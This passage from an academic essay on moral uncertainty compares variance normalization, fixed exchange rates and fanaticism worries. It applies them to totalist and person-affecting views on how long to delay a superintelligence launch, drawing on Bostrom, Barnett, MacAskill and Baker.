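|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.003 |

With the fixed rate, a 10 per cent credence in totalism is enough to make almost any useful delay worthwhile. Under the broad rule, a person with that credence requires three-quarters of the risk reduction she would require if she cared only about people now alive, so how much a year of safety research would achieve still matters to her decision.

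Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that normalization avoids fanaticism only by making decisions entirely insensitive to differences in moral stakes. This objection is too strong when applied to the broad rule, which clearly distinguishes a delay that saves 5 percentage points from one that saves 0.05. The broad rule does, however, remove any difference between theories in how much is at stake overall.

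### Other decisions about the long-term future

The near-equal influence of the two views also depends on AI being the only exceptional decision on both. On totalism, AI is probably one of several, along with decisions about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and space settlement. On a person-affecting view, it may be the only one, because none of the others could give living people centuries of extra life.

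Suppose that out of 10,000 decisions, 9 affect the long-term future but have ordinary stakes for people alive today, and one other is about when to launch superintelligence.

| | Ordinary | Other long-term | AI launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per 10,000 | 9,990 | 9 | 1 |
| Totalist stake | 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Person-affecting stake | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Totalist stake after scaling | 0.000000003 | 32 | 32 |
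| Person-affecting stake after scaling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.5 |
| Credence in totalism needed | over 99.99% | 0.3% | 76% |

Totalism's influence is now spread over ten decisions, while the person-affecting view's influence is nearly all in one. If she gives the two views equal credence, she should follow totalism on pandemics and the person-affecting view on AI, even though the totalist stake is the same in both. The result resembles a trade between two people who each give way on what matters less to them.

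This is a reasonable way to divide influence if she will really face all these decisions, but less so if she will only face the one about AI. Totalism would then lose influence over the AI launch in return for influence over decisions that never come up. If pandemics and nuclear war had never been possible, totalism would have needed a credence of only 50 per cent to prevail on AI. It is hard to see why the mere possibility of other catastrophes should make her less willing to delay AI.

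### The measure over options

All these results depend on how often high-stakes decisions occur, which is part of the measure over options. MacAskill and colleagues note that the measure's weights need not be estimates of how likely the options are, which leaves open how large each weight should be.

One natural measure is the person's current credence about which decisions she will face. Suppose one in ten of the decisions that the head of an AI company will face affects the long-term future, compared with one in ten million for an ordinary voter. If the stakes of these decisions are ordinary on the person-affecting view and enormous on totalism, the scaled totalist stake is 3.2 for the company head and about 3,200 for the voter. Totalism then decides the company head's choice at a credence of 24 per cent or more, and the voter's at 0.03 per cent or more. On this measure, the more often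 people make decisions about AI, the less weight they should give totalism in each one. The company head and the voter could therefore disagree about whether to delay AI even if they had the same moral beliefs and the same evidence about it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject current credences for a related reason. The weights, and with them the exchange rate between theories, would change whenever an agent made a decision or learned something about the world. If normalization is meant to describe how theories really compare, the exchange rate should not depend on what she did recently. Changing weights can also lead her to make choices she knows she will regret.

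They propose using her fundamental prior instead, which is the set of credences she would start from before considering any evidence. This prior never changes, so the exchange rate doesn't either. Where the prior comes from depends on one's view of probability. For a subjective Bayesian, who thinks that rational people can start from very different credences, her prior is a fact about her psychology. An objective Bayesian thinks that rationality limits which priors are acceptable, perhaps to just one. They don't take sides between these views, and assume only that she has some prior.

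The assumption may be true, but it barely helps her apply the rule to AI. She would need to know what share of her possible decisions affect the long-term future, setting aside everything she has learned about physics, history and her own job. Guesses of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million seem about equally defensible, but they imply caps of 10 and 10,000. Introspection is unlikely to reveal which is right. If subjective Bayesians are correct, two people could have different priors without either making a mistake, so the rule might imply that one of them should delay AI and the other should hurry.

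Governments and companies must also decide whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this problem for combining different people's preferences. They reply that variance normalization adds no difficulty, because anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs about probability already has to settle on one set of probabilities. That seems right, but in most policy decisions a modest disagreement about probabilities has a modest effect. Here, officials would have to agree on a prior that none of them can state, and the weight given to all future generations would depend on it.

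The paper also assumes that a person's credence in her options is independent of her credence in moral theories. This is doubtful for AI. Someone convinced of totalism is more likely to work in AI safety, and so to face decisions about extinction. Using the same measure for both theories then misstates how often each would have high stakes if it were true.

### When the future turns out to be larger

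Evidence about the size of the future makes the choice between current credences and a fundamental prior more pressing. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of astronomers who, around the 1920s, began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose someone gives every theory the same gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future. After learning this, she would have to give an unbounded view, on which value can grow without limit, less than a billionth of its previous weight in any choice whose effects she already knew. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd and find variance normalization more plausible.

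But variance normalization has the same problem if the measure follows current credences. In the first model, suppose she learns that there are more galaxies than she thought, which makes the totalist stake in long-term decisions a billion times larger than the 10 billion she had assumed. The typical totalist stake grows by the same factor, so the scaled stake in long-term decisions remains at 100, while every decision whose totalist stake has not changed keeps only a billionth of its weight. Saving a million future lives on Earth, for example, would count for almost nothing.

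A fundamental prior avoids this because it already includes the possibility of a larger universe and does not change when the news arrives. But it lets some swamping return. Suppose one decision in 10,000 affects the long-term future and has an ordinary stake for people now alive. Her prior gives a 99 per cent chance that the future is large and a 1 per cent chance that it is a thousand times larger than that. For simplicity, assume the measure covers decisions as she would face them after learning which is true.

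| What she knows about the future | Totalist stake after scaling | Credence in totalism needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is the smaller size | 1 | 50% |
| She does not yet know | 11 | 8% |
| It is the larger size | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The cap is still 1/√*q*, but *q* is now the prior share of decisions that affect the larger future, which is 1 in a million. Evidence for an outcome she initially thought very unlikely can therefore give totalism much more influence than the original cap of 100. This is reasonable, because discovering that more lives are at stake should strengthen the case for protecting them. It also means the cap limits swamping only on average, over all the evidence she might have received.

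The result in the first row is less welcome. If the larger future were impossible, the scaled stake for the smaller one would be 100. A 1 per cent prior chance of the larger future reduces it to 1, even after she learns that the future is the smaller one. She would give up most of her concern for future people because of a possibility she has ruled out.

### Unbounded theories and infinite variance

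Totalism has no best or worst conceivable option, so a range rule applied to all conceivable options cannot scale it. Averaging the ranges of separate decisions can still work, because a decision with finitely many options and finite values has a best and a worst option. But the average of those ranges may be infinite.

Variance normalization works for an unbounded theory only if extreme values become rare quickly enough. Each decision adds its weight times its squared stake to the average, so doubling the stake quadruples what a decision of the same weight adds. In a series of decisions with ever larger stakes, the variance is finite only if the weight falls by more than a factor of four each time the stake doubles. The mean absolute difference is finite if the weight falls by more than a factor of two. If the weight falls by a factor of three, totalism can therefore be normalized by its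 mean absolute difference but not by its variance.

The weight may not fall so fast. Suppose one decision in 10,000 affects the long-term future, and the futures at stake come in sizes, each twice as large as the last and half as likely. Even the smallest is enormous compared with ordinary stakes, and the person-affecting stake is 1. The table shows how much influence totalism has in a decision about the smallest future, depending on the largest future the measure includes.

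| Largest future, relative to the smallest | Totalist stake after scaling | Credence in totalism needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 100 | 1% |
| About 1,000 times | 3.1 | 24% |
| About 1 million times | 0.1 | 91% |
| About 1 trillion times | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

If the series never ends, the variance is infinite. Dividing any finite stake by an infinite number gives zero, so totalism has no influence on any decision with finite stakes, and she follows the person-affecting view unless she is certain of totalism. The possibility of a very large future, which lets totalism swamp the person-affecting view under a fixed exchange rate, can therefore make totalism lose under variance normalization.

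Baker notes that totalism gives infinite value to a world with infinitely many happy people. If the measure gives any weight to a decision with such a world at stake, the average stake and the average squared stake are both infinite, and none of the six statistics can set a scale for totalism when averaged over all decisions.

If we were certain that the affectable universe contains only about 20 billion galaxies, as *No Easy Eutopia* estimates, no decision could have an infinite stake. But a fundamental prior excludes everything we have learned about galaxies, because it is meant to keep the exchange rate from changing with the evidence. We therefore can't use that evidence to rule out extremely large futures. We could if we used current credences instead, but they still leave some probability that our physics is wrong, and the exchange rate would again change with the evidence.

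A defender could ignore futures above some size, but the table shows how much depends on the cutoff she chooses. She could also switch to the mean absolute difference, which tolerates more extreme values, but this would raise the cap on swamping from 1/√*q* to 1/*q*. A person-affecting view may need similar treatment. The number of people now alive is finite, but the view's variance could also be infinite if the measure gives enough weight to extremely long lives. The relative influence of the two theories would then depend on how we took the limit.

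### Whether totalism overpowers in practice

Greaves and Ord conclude that overpowering is a real possibility under variance normalization when populations are large enough. They call it "an entirely open question" whether it would happen with realistic numbers. The possibility of overpowering is compatible with a cap on the scaled stake, because the cap depends on what share of the measure the decisions make up. If we hold the measure fixed and imagine a single decision about larger and larger futures, its stake grows without limit while the typical stake stays the same. Such decisions must make up a smaller and smaller share of the measure, so their cap rises too.

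The model can't settle their second point, because nobody knows the right measure, but it does show that the result depends much more on how common long-term decisions are than on the size of the future. In their extinction example, totalism needs a credence of 1.4 per cent if one decision in 10,000 affects the long-term future and 9 per cent if one in a hundred does. In their space settlement example, the totalist stake is 100 million times the person-affecting stake, a ratio a million times larger than in the extinction example, yet the required credences are still 1 per cent and 9 per cent.

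How exceptional the decision is for people now alive matters just as much. In Greaves and Ord's extinction example, each living person gives up a thousandth of a lifetime, or about five weeks. That sacrifice is small enough to count as ordinary, so a totalist minority can still prevail. A long delay to superintelligence could deprive each living person of centuries of life, which makes it exceptional on both views. If one decision in 10,000 has stakes of that kind and the measure gives little weight to much larger futures, someone with 10 per cent credence in totalism should pay for asteroid detection as a totalist would. On the same assumptions, she should not delay superintelligence by 50 years to lower the risk of extinction from 20 to 2 per cent.

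## Which versions of each view get a say

The calculations so far assumed that under totalism an AI takeover is as bad as any other extinction, and that under a person-affecting view only life expectancy matters. People who hold these views can reject either assumption, and an equal-say rule may then give a different answer about delay.

### Totalism if AI minds count

Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety first compares a short delay with the loss of humanity's whole future. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that the comparison suits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably build a civilization of their own and might settle the galaxy. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be terrible for the eight billion people who died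 but would not end civilization. He has also argued that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which a totalist has no reason to share if AIs can have good lives too.

How much this weakens the totalist case depends on *r*, the value of the future after an AI takeover divided by its value if humans stay in control. A launch with a takeover risk of *P* has a totalist value of 1 − *P* × (1 − *r*). Cutting the risk by 18 percentage points gains 18 per cent of the future's value if *r* is 0, but only 1.8 per cent if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, a totalist would welcome a takeover, apart from the deaths of people now alive.

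The table applies this to the choice between launching now, with a 20 per cent risk, and waiting 50 years, with a 2 per cent risk. It gives the credence in totalism above which a person should wait. The broad column keeps the earlier rate of 39 years of life per living person for each percentage point of extinction risk. It assumes that asteroids and other disasters that leave no successors set that rate. The last column again assumes 70 trillion future lives.

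| Value of an AI-run future relative to a human one | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Fixed exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 91% | 4% |
| 99% | 50% | 99% | 44% |
| 110% | never wait | never wait | never wait |

Under a narrow rule, Barnett's argument changes nothing until an AI-run future is almost as good as a human one, because the rule scales totalism's smaller differences in value back up to full size. Under a fixed exchange rate, a 4 per cent credence in totalism can still decide the matter even if the totalist accepts most of the argument. The broad rule and the fixed exchange rate both shrink the totalist case for delay in proportion to 1 − *r*, but the case starts out much weaker under the broad rule, so the credence needed there rises to 91 per cent when *r* is 0.9.

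Critics of the argument doubt that *r* is anywhere near 1, because AIs might have no experiences at all. A takeover could then leave what Bostrom once called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection assumes without justification that biological brains have a special moral quality that computers lack. He adds that even if the objection is right, delay helps only if it permanently changes who controls the world, because delaying an inevitable takeover only postpones the loss.

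Another objection is that AIs would probably value different things from us and so build a worse world. Barnett answers that an AI civilization could be much better or much worse than ours, and that without evidence we should suspend judgment. Charlie Guthmann, replying to him on the forum, suspects that a single misaligned AI would turn resources into well-being less efficiently than people would, though he has very little confidence in this.

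Suspending judgment does not make a totalist indifferent, however. With 70 trillion lives at stake, she favours waiting 50 years unless her average estimate of *r* is above about 0.995. If she thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.4, the average is 0.95 and she should still wait. Barnett's argument succeeds against totalism only if the good possibilities outweigh the bad ones or balance them almost exactly. But it does show that whether a totalist favours waiting depends on a quantity that nobody knows how to estimate.

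### Giving weight to both perspectives

Barnett's positive case for faster AI is that people alive today would get better medicine and much greater wealth. He relies on these effects because he thinks they are the only ones anyone can predict. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, so he finds claims about the next billion years not credible. He also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the risk, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them, found the faults and fixed them. The commenter titotal accepts that societies learn this way but points out that adapting is harder when change is very fast, which is a reason against acceleration.

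Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He says that nearly a billion people would die during such a decade. (At the current rate of 62 million a year, the figure is about 620 million.)

With a starting risk of 20 per cent, Bostrom's formula implies that the one-year delay adds about 110 years to the average living person's expected life, so a person-affecting view already favours it. The ten-year delay shortens her expected life by about 228 years. At the fixed exchange rate, the one-point reduction in risk is worth 8,750 years per living person, so anyone with more than about 3 per cent credence in totalism would have to accept the ten-year delay. On the broad scale, the reduction is worth 39 years, and only someone with more than 85 per cent credence in totalism would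 have to accept the delay.

Barnett has said in forum discussions that he gives substantial weight both to people who exist now and to an impartial concern for everyone. He finds the case for acceleration fairly strong when considering existing people, and the impartial case for delay weak and uncertain, so he favors acceleration. This resembles an informal equal-say rule. Someone who just added up the stakes could not reason this way, because even a weak argument about trillions of lives can outweigh a strong one about billions.

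Barnett's rule is broad, though, because it lets totalism count for less when totalism only weakly favors one option, whereas a narrow rule would amplify that preference. He also gives no scale for comparing weak cases with strong ones. He refuses to let future people dominate because, he says, he can't take seriously any moral framework on which people now alive barely matter. That is an objection to swamping itself, so someone who finds swamping acceptable has no reason to share his conclusion.

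### What existing people care about

Critics of Bostrom's paper question his version of the person-affecting view. Haggstrom objects to its "single-minded focus on people alive today", especially since Bostrom did much to draw attention to future generations. He thinks this restriction lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere output of a calculation, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the impersonal one. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and he expects that most people would be appalled if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

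Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. Ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand, but a count of healthy years of life leaves all this out. Another commenter argued that, under the same model, every previous generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

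On the simplest calculation, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk of death is below 97 per cent. A further objection is that this treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the second, since the survivors could have descendants. But almost everyone would think it monstrous to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

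Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent figure shows only where life expectancy breaks even, and does not make such a risk acceptable. He also thinks killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same. He treats the purely person-affecting stance as one possible part of a more complex view, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories bargain with one another. He does not endorse the stance all things considered. His position makes the paper a reasonable input to an equal-say rule, and it answers the charge that he ignores future people better than it answers Kulveit's criticism.

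Bostrom says that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis he set aside. But a living person can want humanity to survive after her death, and on many accounts of well-being, the fulfilment of that wish is good for her. A person-affecting view that accepts such an account has to include the wish.

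To test how much this matters, one commenter reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

The sacrifice implies quite a strong concern for humanity, though it sounds modest. By the eleventh year, the average person loses about 26 years of expected life for each further percentage point of safety. If people would give up 10 years of life per point, the best delay would be about five and a half years. In the example with three launch dates, waiting 5 years is better than launching now on a person-affecting view alone if people would give up more than about 13 years of life per point, and waiting 50 years is best if they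 would give up more than about 49.

Nobody in the discussion had a good measure of how much people would actually give up. One participant predicted that any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive stayed happy. Another noted that birth rates are falling and that participants in a study by Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. These observations are compatible with a moderate concern for humanity, which could be enough to change the person-affecting verdict from launching now to waiting 5 years.

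### Two totalist versions, separately and together

Someone unsure which version of a view is right has to decide how to enter the versions into the calculation. Suppose a person has 40 per cent credence in Bostrom's version of the person-affecting view and 30 per cent in each of two versions of totalism. Human totalism counts only human well-being, so it assigns no value to a future run by AIs. All-minds totalism also counts the well-being of AIs, and she believes an AI civilization would have 10 per cent more well-being than a human one. Both versions of totalism assign the same value to a future in which humans stay in control.

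Human totalism favours waiting 50 years because that gives the lowest risk of takeover. All-minds totalism favours launching now, but its gaps between options are only a tenth as large. The table shows the combined scores under narrow variance normalization for three ways of handling these two versions of totalism.

| Treatment of the two totalist versions | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 50 years |
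|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize each separately | **0.32** | 0.24 | −0.56 |
| Put both on one common scale | −0.06 | **0.11** | −0.05 |
| Merge them, then normalize the result | −0.28 | 0.03 | **0.25** |

Each treatment leads to a different launch date, even though the credences, risks and values are the same. Normalizing the versions separately multiplies the stakes of all-minds totalism by ten relative to those of human totalism, so the two cancel out exactly. The person-affecting view then determines the launch date with 40 per cent of the credence. Merging replaces both versions with their average, which still favours a long delay because the stakes are higher under human totalism. This average gets the full 60 per cent of the credence.

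The common scale divides both versions of totalism by the same number, chosen so that their average variance equals that of the person-affecting view. All-minds totalism still has the smaller stakes of the two, but it counts against delay.

Splitting a theory into versions makes no difference if the versions rank and space the options identically, because their credences add up to the credence of the original theory. Splitting matters only when the versions disagree, as totalists do about AI minds.

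### Theories comparable only with each other

MacAskill and colleagues discuss what to do when some theories are comparable with each other but not with the rest. Their example of two obviously comparable theories is a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. Saving a human life is equally good on both. Normalizing them separately would make it less good on the second theory, because including animals widens the spread of values and so leads to a smaller multiplier.

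A natural alternative is to merge each set of comparable theories first and then normalize the merged results against the remaining theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject this because an option can win because a person loses confidence in a theory that ranks it highest. In the launch-date example, the reverse can happen, and gaining confidence in a theory that favours launching immediately can lengthen the delay. Suppose she begins with equal credence in human totalism and the person-affecting view, and so favours a 5-year delay. She then gives 10 per cent credence to all-minds totalism, which ranks launching immediately highest, taking 5 percentage points from each of the other theories. The method then favours a 50-year delay, because the merged version of totalism still ranks the dates as human totalism does and now has 55 per cent of the credence.

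MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively prefer the common scale. They would treat the variance of all the values on a set's shared scale as equal to the variance of each theory outside the set. The calculation can also include theories that only rank options, by scoring each option on how many others it beats and how many it loses to.

But the common scale has the same fault in this example. If both totalist versions count equally in the average variance, she again switches from 5 years to 50. All-minds totalism has a small variance, so including it lowers the average, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges the gaps of human totalism. Weighting the average by credence reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. She would then keep the 5-year delay, but someone who began with 53 per cent credence in human totalism and 47 per cent in the person-affecting view would still switch to 50 years.

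She could avoid this by fixing in advance which versions belong to the set and how much each contributes to the scale. A theory's multiplier would then stay the same when her credences changed. Separate normalization also has this advantage, but it ignores what the two versions of totalism have in common.

A common scale also requires deciding whether to measure each version from its own average. Suppose all-minds totalism counts minds in distant galaxies that nobody on Earth can affect. These minds add the same amount to the value of every option, so they should not affect the choice. But if she pools the raw values of both versions, the gap between their averages adds to the variance and reduces the influence of both. If the added amount equals the value of the whole human future, the recommendation changes from a 5-year delay to launching now. The calculations in the table avoid this problem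 by measuring each version from its own average.

Deciding which theories share a scale is harder. MacAskill and colleagues find it just as obvious that totalism shares a unit of well-being with a utilitarianism that counts only people who now exist. By that standard, the person-affecting view belongs on the same scale as both versions of totalism, and swamping returns. To get the results in the table, she has to accept the comparison between the two totalist versions but reject a very similar comparison between totalism and the person-affecting view.

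Grouping is also a problem for people who reject equal-say rules. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a proposal by Gustafsson, based on a suggestion by Christian Tarsney, to follow whichever class of mutually comparable theories has the most credence. Suppose a person has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to the worst off, and no two of these theories are comparable. Under the proposal, she should follow utilitarianism even when it conflicts with all 98 others. Variance normalization avoids this result because the weights of the 98 theories can add up against an option.

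### Uncertainty about facts

Suppose instead that she is sure the well-being of AIs counts, but doesn't know whether the AIs that take over would be conscious. She thinks a takeover is equally likely to leave a worthless future or one 10 per cent better than a human future. She now has only one version of totalism to consider, with 60 per cent credence, and it gives an AI-run future an average value of 0.55, where a human future is worth 1. If she averages over the facts before normalizing, the rule rescales only the average, and she should wait 50 years. When the same disagreement was between two moral theories and she normalized them separately, the rule implied that she should launch now.

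This makes it important to classify the uncertainty correctly, which is difficult when it concerns AI minds. Whether an AI has experiences looks like a question of fact, but whether a mind without experiences can matter morally is a question of value, and many people are unsure about both. An adviser could change the recommended launch date by 50 years just by classifying the same doubt differently.

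MacAskill and colleagues report a related problem that Tarsney raised. One theory always values options A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. Another agrees if a certain fact holds but reverses the values if it does not. A person has credence 4/9 in the first theory, 2/9 in the second theory and the fact holding, and 3/9 in the second theory and the fact not holding. The second theory's average values for A, B and C are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Normalization stretches these small differences, and C wins. If she then learns that the fact does not hold, her credences in the two theories become 4/7 and 3/7 and A wins, although she has just ruled out a possibility in which A was best.

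The reply they tentatively favour is to consider moral and factual possibilities together instead of first reducing each theory to its averages. In Tarsney's case, this means setting the second theory's scale by the values 20, 10 and 0 that it assigns when the facts are known. A then wins both before and after she learns the truth. A disadvantage is that the method overrides moral theories that reject averaging over risks, such as one on which we should always try to avoid the worst possible outcome.

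If she applies this only to her doubt about AI consciousness, and measures the spread of the options separately for each possibility, she gets the 5-year delay. She gets the same result if the doubt is moral and the two versions share a common scale, so she no longer has to decide whether the doubt is moral or factual. But whether a particular launch would end in takeover is also a factual uncertainty. In the original example, with one version of each view, treating it the same way raises the credence in totalism needed for a 50-year delay from 54 to 71 per cent, assuming that a launch that would succeed on one date would also succeed on any later date.

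The method also makes Barnett's doubts about predicting the distant future matter more. If delay could make the far future much better or much worse, and the two possibilities nearly cancel out, the launch dates have similar average values under totalism. A narrow rule that normalizes those averages enlarges the small remaining difference and gives totalism its full influence. If the scale instead reflects how far apart the possible outcomes are, the difference stays small and totalism has little influence on the launch date.

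## Whether high stakes should be evened out

Every calculation so far has assumed that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. But fairness doesn't require this, because theories have no interests. A committee that always ignores one of its members treats her unfairly, while a person-affecting view loses nothing when totalism outweighs it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord raise this objection to their own principle in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Someone might be unfair to Kantianism by giving it too little credence, but not by letting other theories outweigh it. If a decision matters little according to a theory, that theory should presumably have less influence over it.

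### The value of a year of life

The objection is especially hard to answer here, because totalism and a person-affecting view seem to share a unit, the value of a happy year for someone alive today. To use an equal-say rule, we have to reject that shared unit. In the launch-date example, broad variance normalization made one percentage point of extinction risk worth 39 years of life for each living person. With 70 trillion future lives and a shared unit, the figure was 8,750 years. To get from 8,750 to 39, we have to treat a year of a living person's life as worth about 224 times as much on the person-affecting view as on totalism. If the future were a thousand times larger and the rule still gave 39 years, the factor would be 224,000, but nothing in totalism suggests that a year of a living person's life matters less when the future is larger.

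### Three aims of normalization

How serious this is depends on what the rule is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims, which they illustrate with people's preferences. Someone who gives everyone's preferences the same range might believe that everyone's best and worst outcomes really are equally far apart. She might admit that one person, a "utility monster", has far stronger preferences than anyone else, but shrink them so that he doesn't always get his way. Or she might think there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and want a common scale only so that people can reach a fair agreement. Likewise, a rule for moral theories might be meant to reflect how they really compare, to override that comparison so that no one theory dominates, or to supply a scale where none exists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between these aims, and they disagree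 among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

The factor of 224 is very hard to believe as a description of how totalism and a person-affecting view compare. It comes from the spread of stakes across decisions, which is not part of either view's explanation of why a year of life is good.

Whether the rule could supply a missing scale depends on why someone holds a person-affecting view. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two obstacles to comparing theories. Some theories differ so much about what makes an option choice-worthy that no common measure seems to exist. Others agree about that, but their units are still arbitrary. A person might think that morality consists of what we owe to particular people, and that we can't owe anything to someone who will never exist. Totalism, which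 is about making the world better, could then measure something else entirely, which would give her some reason to use an equal-say rule. But the person-affecting view in the launch-date calculations just adds up expected years of life. That is very close to totalism with fewer people in the sum, and MacAskill and colleagues find it obvious that two such views share a unit.

For those views, the remaining aim is to override the real comparison. A person with this aim accepts that far more is at stake on totalism but doesn't give those stakes their full weight. She needs a reason for this, and fairness to theories isn't a good one. We might shrink a utility monster's preferences because other people would suffer if he always got his way. If totalism decides the matter, people alive today may lose centuries of life, but that is a moral reason against delay, and her credence in the person-affecting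 view already gives it weight.

### Exchange rates that depend on the person

On the philosopher Stefan Riedener's constructivist account, comparisons between theories result from an ideal deliberation about what one ought to do given one's uncertainty. Norms for forming beliefs, such as changing one's existing beliefs no more than necessary, guide that deliberation. He denies that there is any comparison to report or override that holds independently of the people who are uncertain about the theories.

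This might work for AI as follows. Suppose a woman has 10 per cent credence in totalism and 90 per cent in a person-affecting view, and concludes after careful thought that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth exactly one year of everyone's life. A one-point cut must then be worth as much on totalism as nine years of everyone's life are on the person-affecting view, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. She should use the same rate if her credences change, so with equal credence in the two views she would give up nine years per point.

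If her considered judgments rule out swamping, so will her exchange rate, and she doesn't need a variance or a measure over options. But people turn to a theory of moral uncertainty because they don't know what to do. Someone who is sure how much to spend on asteroid detection could work out a rate from that and apply it to AI, but this doesn't help someone who is equally unsure about both.

Makins also makes the scale depend on the decision-maker, but through her desires. The decision-maker asks how much she would want a delay if totalism were true, not how much value totalism assigns to it. If she cares about morality but also about her own life and family, she might want the delay quite strongly without wanting it trillions of times more than anything else. This avoids swamping and doesn't require theories to have comparable numbers. But it is an account of how to pursue one's ends rationally,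 so it gives little reason to delay to someone who would care very little about future people even if totalism were true. It is also unclear whose desires a government should use.

### Fanaticism

The main reason for overriding the real comparison is that a theory someone considers almost certainly false could otherwise determine how she lives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism. She gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a near-absolutist view, which forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of saving a life, telling a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 1,000,000, or 10⁹⁴, lives. She must therefore tell the truth even if a lie would save billions of people, a conclusion they call perverse.

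According to this defence, a rule should be neutral between moral views, so that someone who is very confident in any theory won't generally have to do things that are very bad according to it. That is a reasonable aim for a rule for acting on one's beliefs, and the defence doesn't depend on being fair to theories.

The ban on lying is a poor analogy for totalism, though. Greaves and Ord's minimum credence for totalism and its relatives is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the credence in the example. At 0.0001 per cent credence, totalism would justify waiting 50 years instead of 5 only if the future held at least about 390 quadrillion lives, far more than 70 trillion. Larger futures are possible, so totalism can be fanatical in this sense, but a person with 30 per cent credence in totalism who favours delay isn't acting on a fringe theory. She is more like someone who wears a seatbelt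 although she doesn't expect to crash, which is one of Makins's examples of sensible concern for high stakes. Makins describes such concern and swamping as two aspects of the same thing.

The fear of fanaticism therefore supports limiting how far stakes can outweigh credence, which is a weaker demand than equal influence. Someone who wants to prevent any theory with less than 5 per cent credence from overruling a single rival with the rest could cap the ratio of their stakes at 19 to 1 and leave smaller ratios alone. That cap would be openly arbitrary. Broad variance normalization also caps swamping, but the level depends on how common high-stakes decisions are, and nobody chose it for its effect on fanaticism.

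### Two verdicts on normalization

Baker thinks that avoiding fanaticism does not justify insensitivity to stakes, and gives the example of a person who has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding ethics of helping people in extreme poverty and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*. Dudeism teaches that life is complicated and people should take it easy. It seems clear that she should spend much more of her time and money on the poor than on bowling, yet normalization gives the two outlooks an equal say.

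The Dudeism example is a good argument against evening out stakes in general. It is weaker when applied to AI delay because, unlike Dudeism, a person-affecting view also makes the launch date matter enormously if superintelligence could give eight billion people centuries of extra life. The closest parallel in the launch-date examples was the case where safety research was nearly useless, and a narrow rule gave totalism its full influence over a difference of a twentieth of a percentage point.

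Another part of Baker's paper unexpectedly lends normalization some support. An amplification of a theory ranks and spaces the options in the same way but makes everything matter more. MacAskill and colleagues accept that amplifications are distinct theories, and Baker argues that we can't rule out extreme ones, since they give the same verdicts and explanations as the original. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent of her credence in the person-affecting view to a version amplified a million times. Her person-affecting stakes are then about 10,000 times larger on average, and at the fixed exchange rate a percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to under 11 months of life per person instead of 8,750 years. The person-affecting view now usually swamps totalism, unless she has similar credence in an amplified totalism. Normalization removes the problem because it assigns the same numbers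 to a theory and all its amplifications.

Baker concludes overall that maximizing expected choice-worthiness looks worse than non-fanatical rivals such as a moral parliament. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms.

| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
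|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the room on the right, although it has 99 per cent credence in a theory that favours the one on the left. Szabo and colleagues call a method fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options one starts with, adding theories whose combined credence is no higher than that level can settle the ranking. They prove that maximizing expected choice-worthiness is fanatical at every level, however low.

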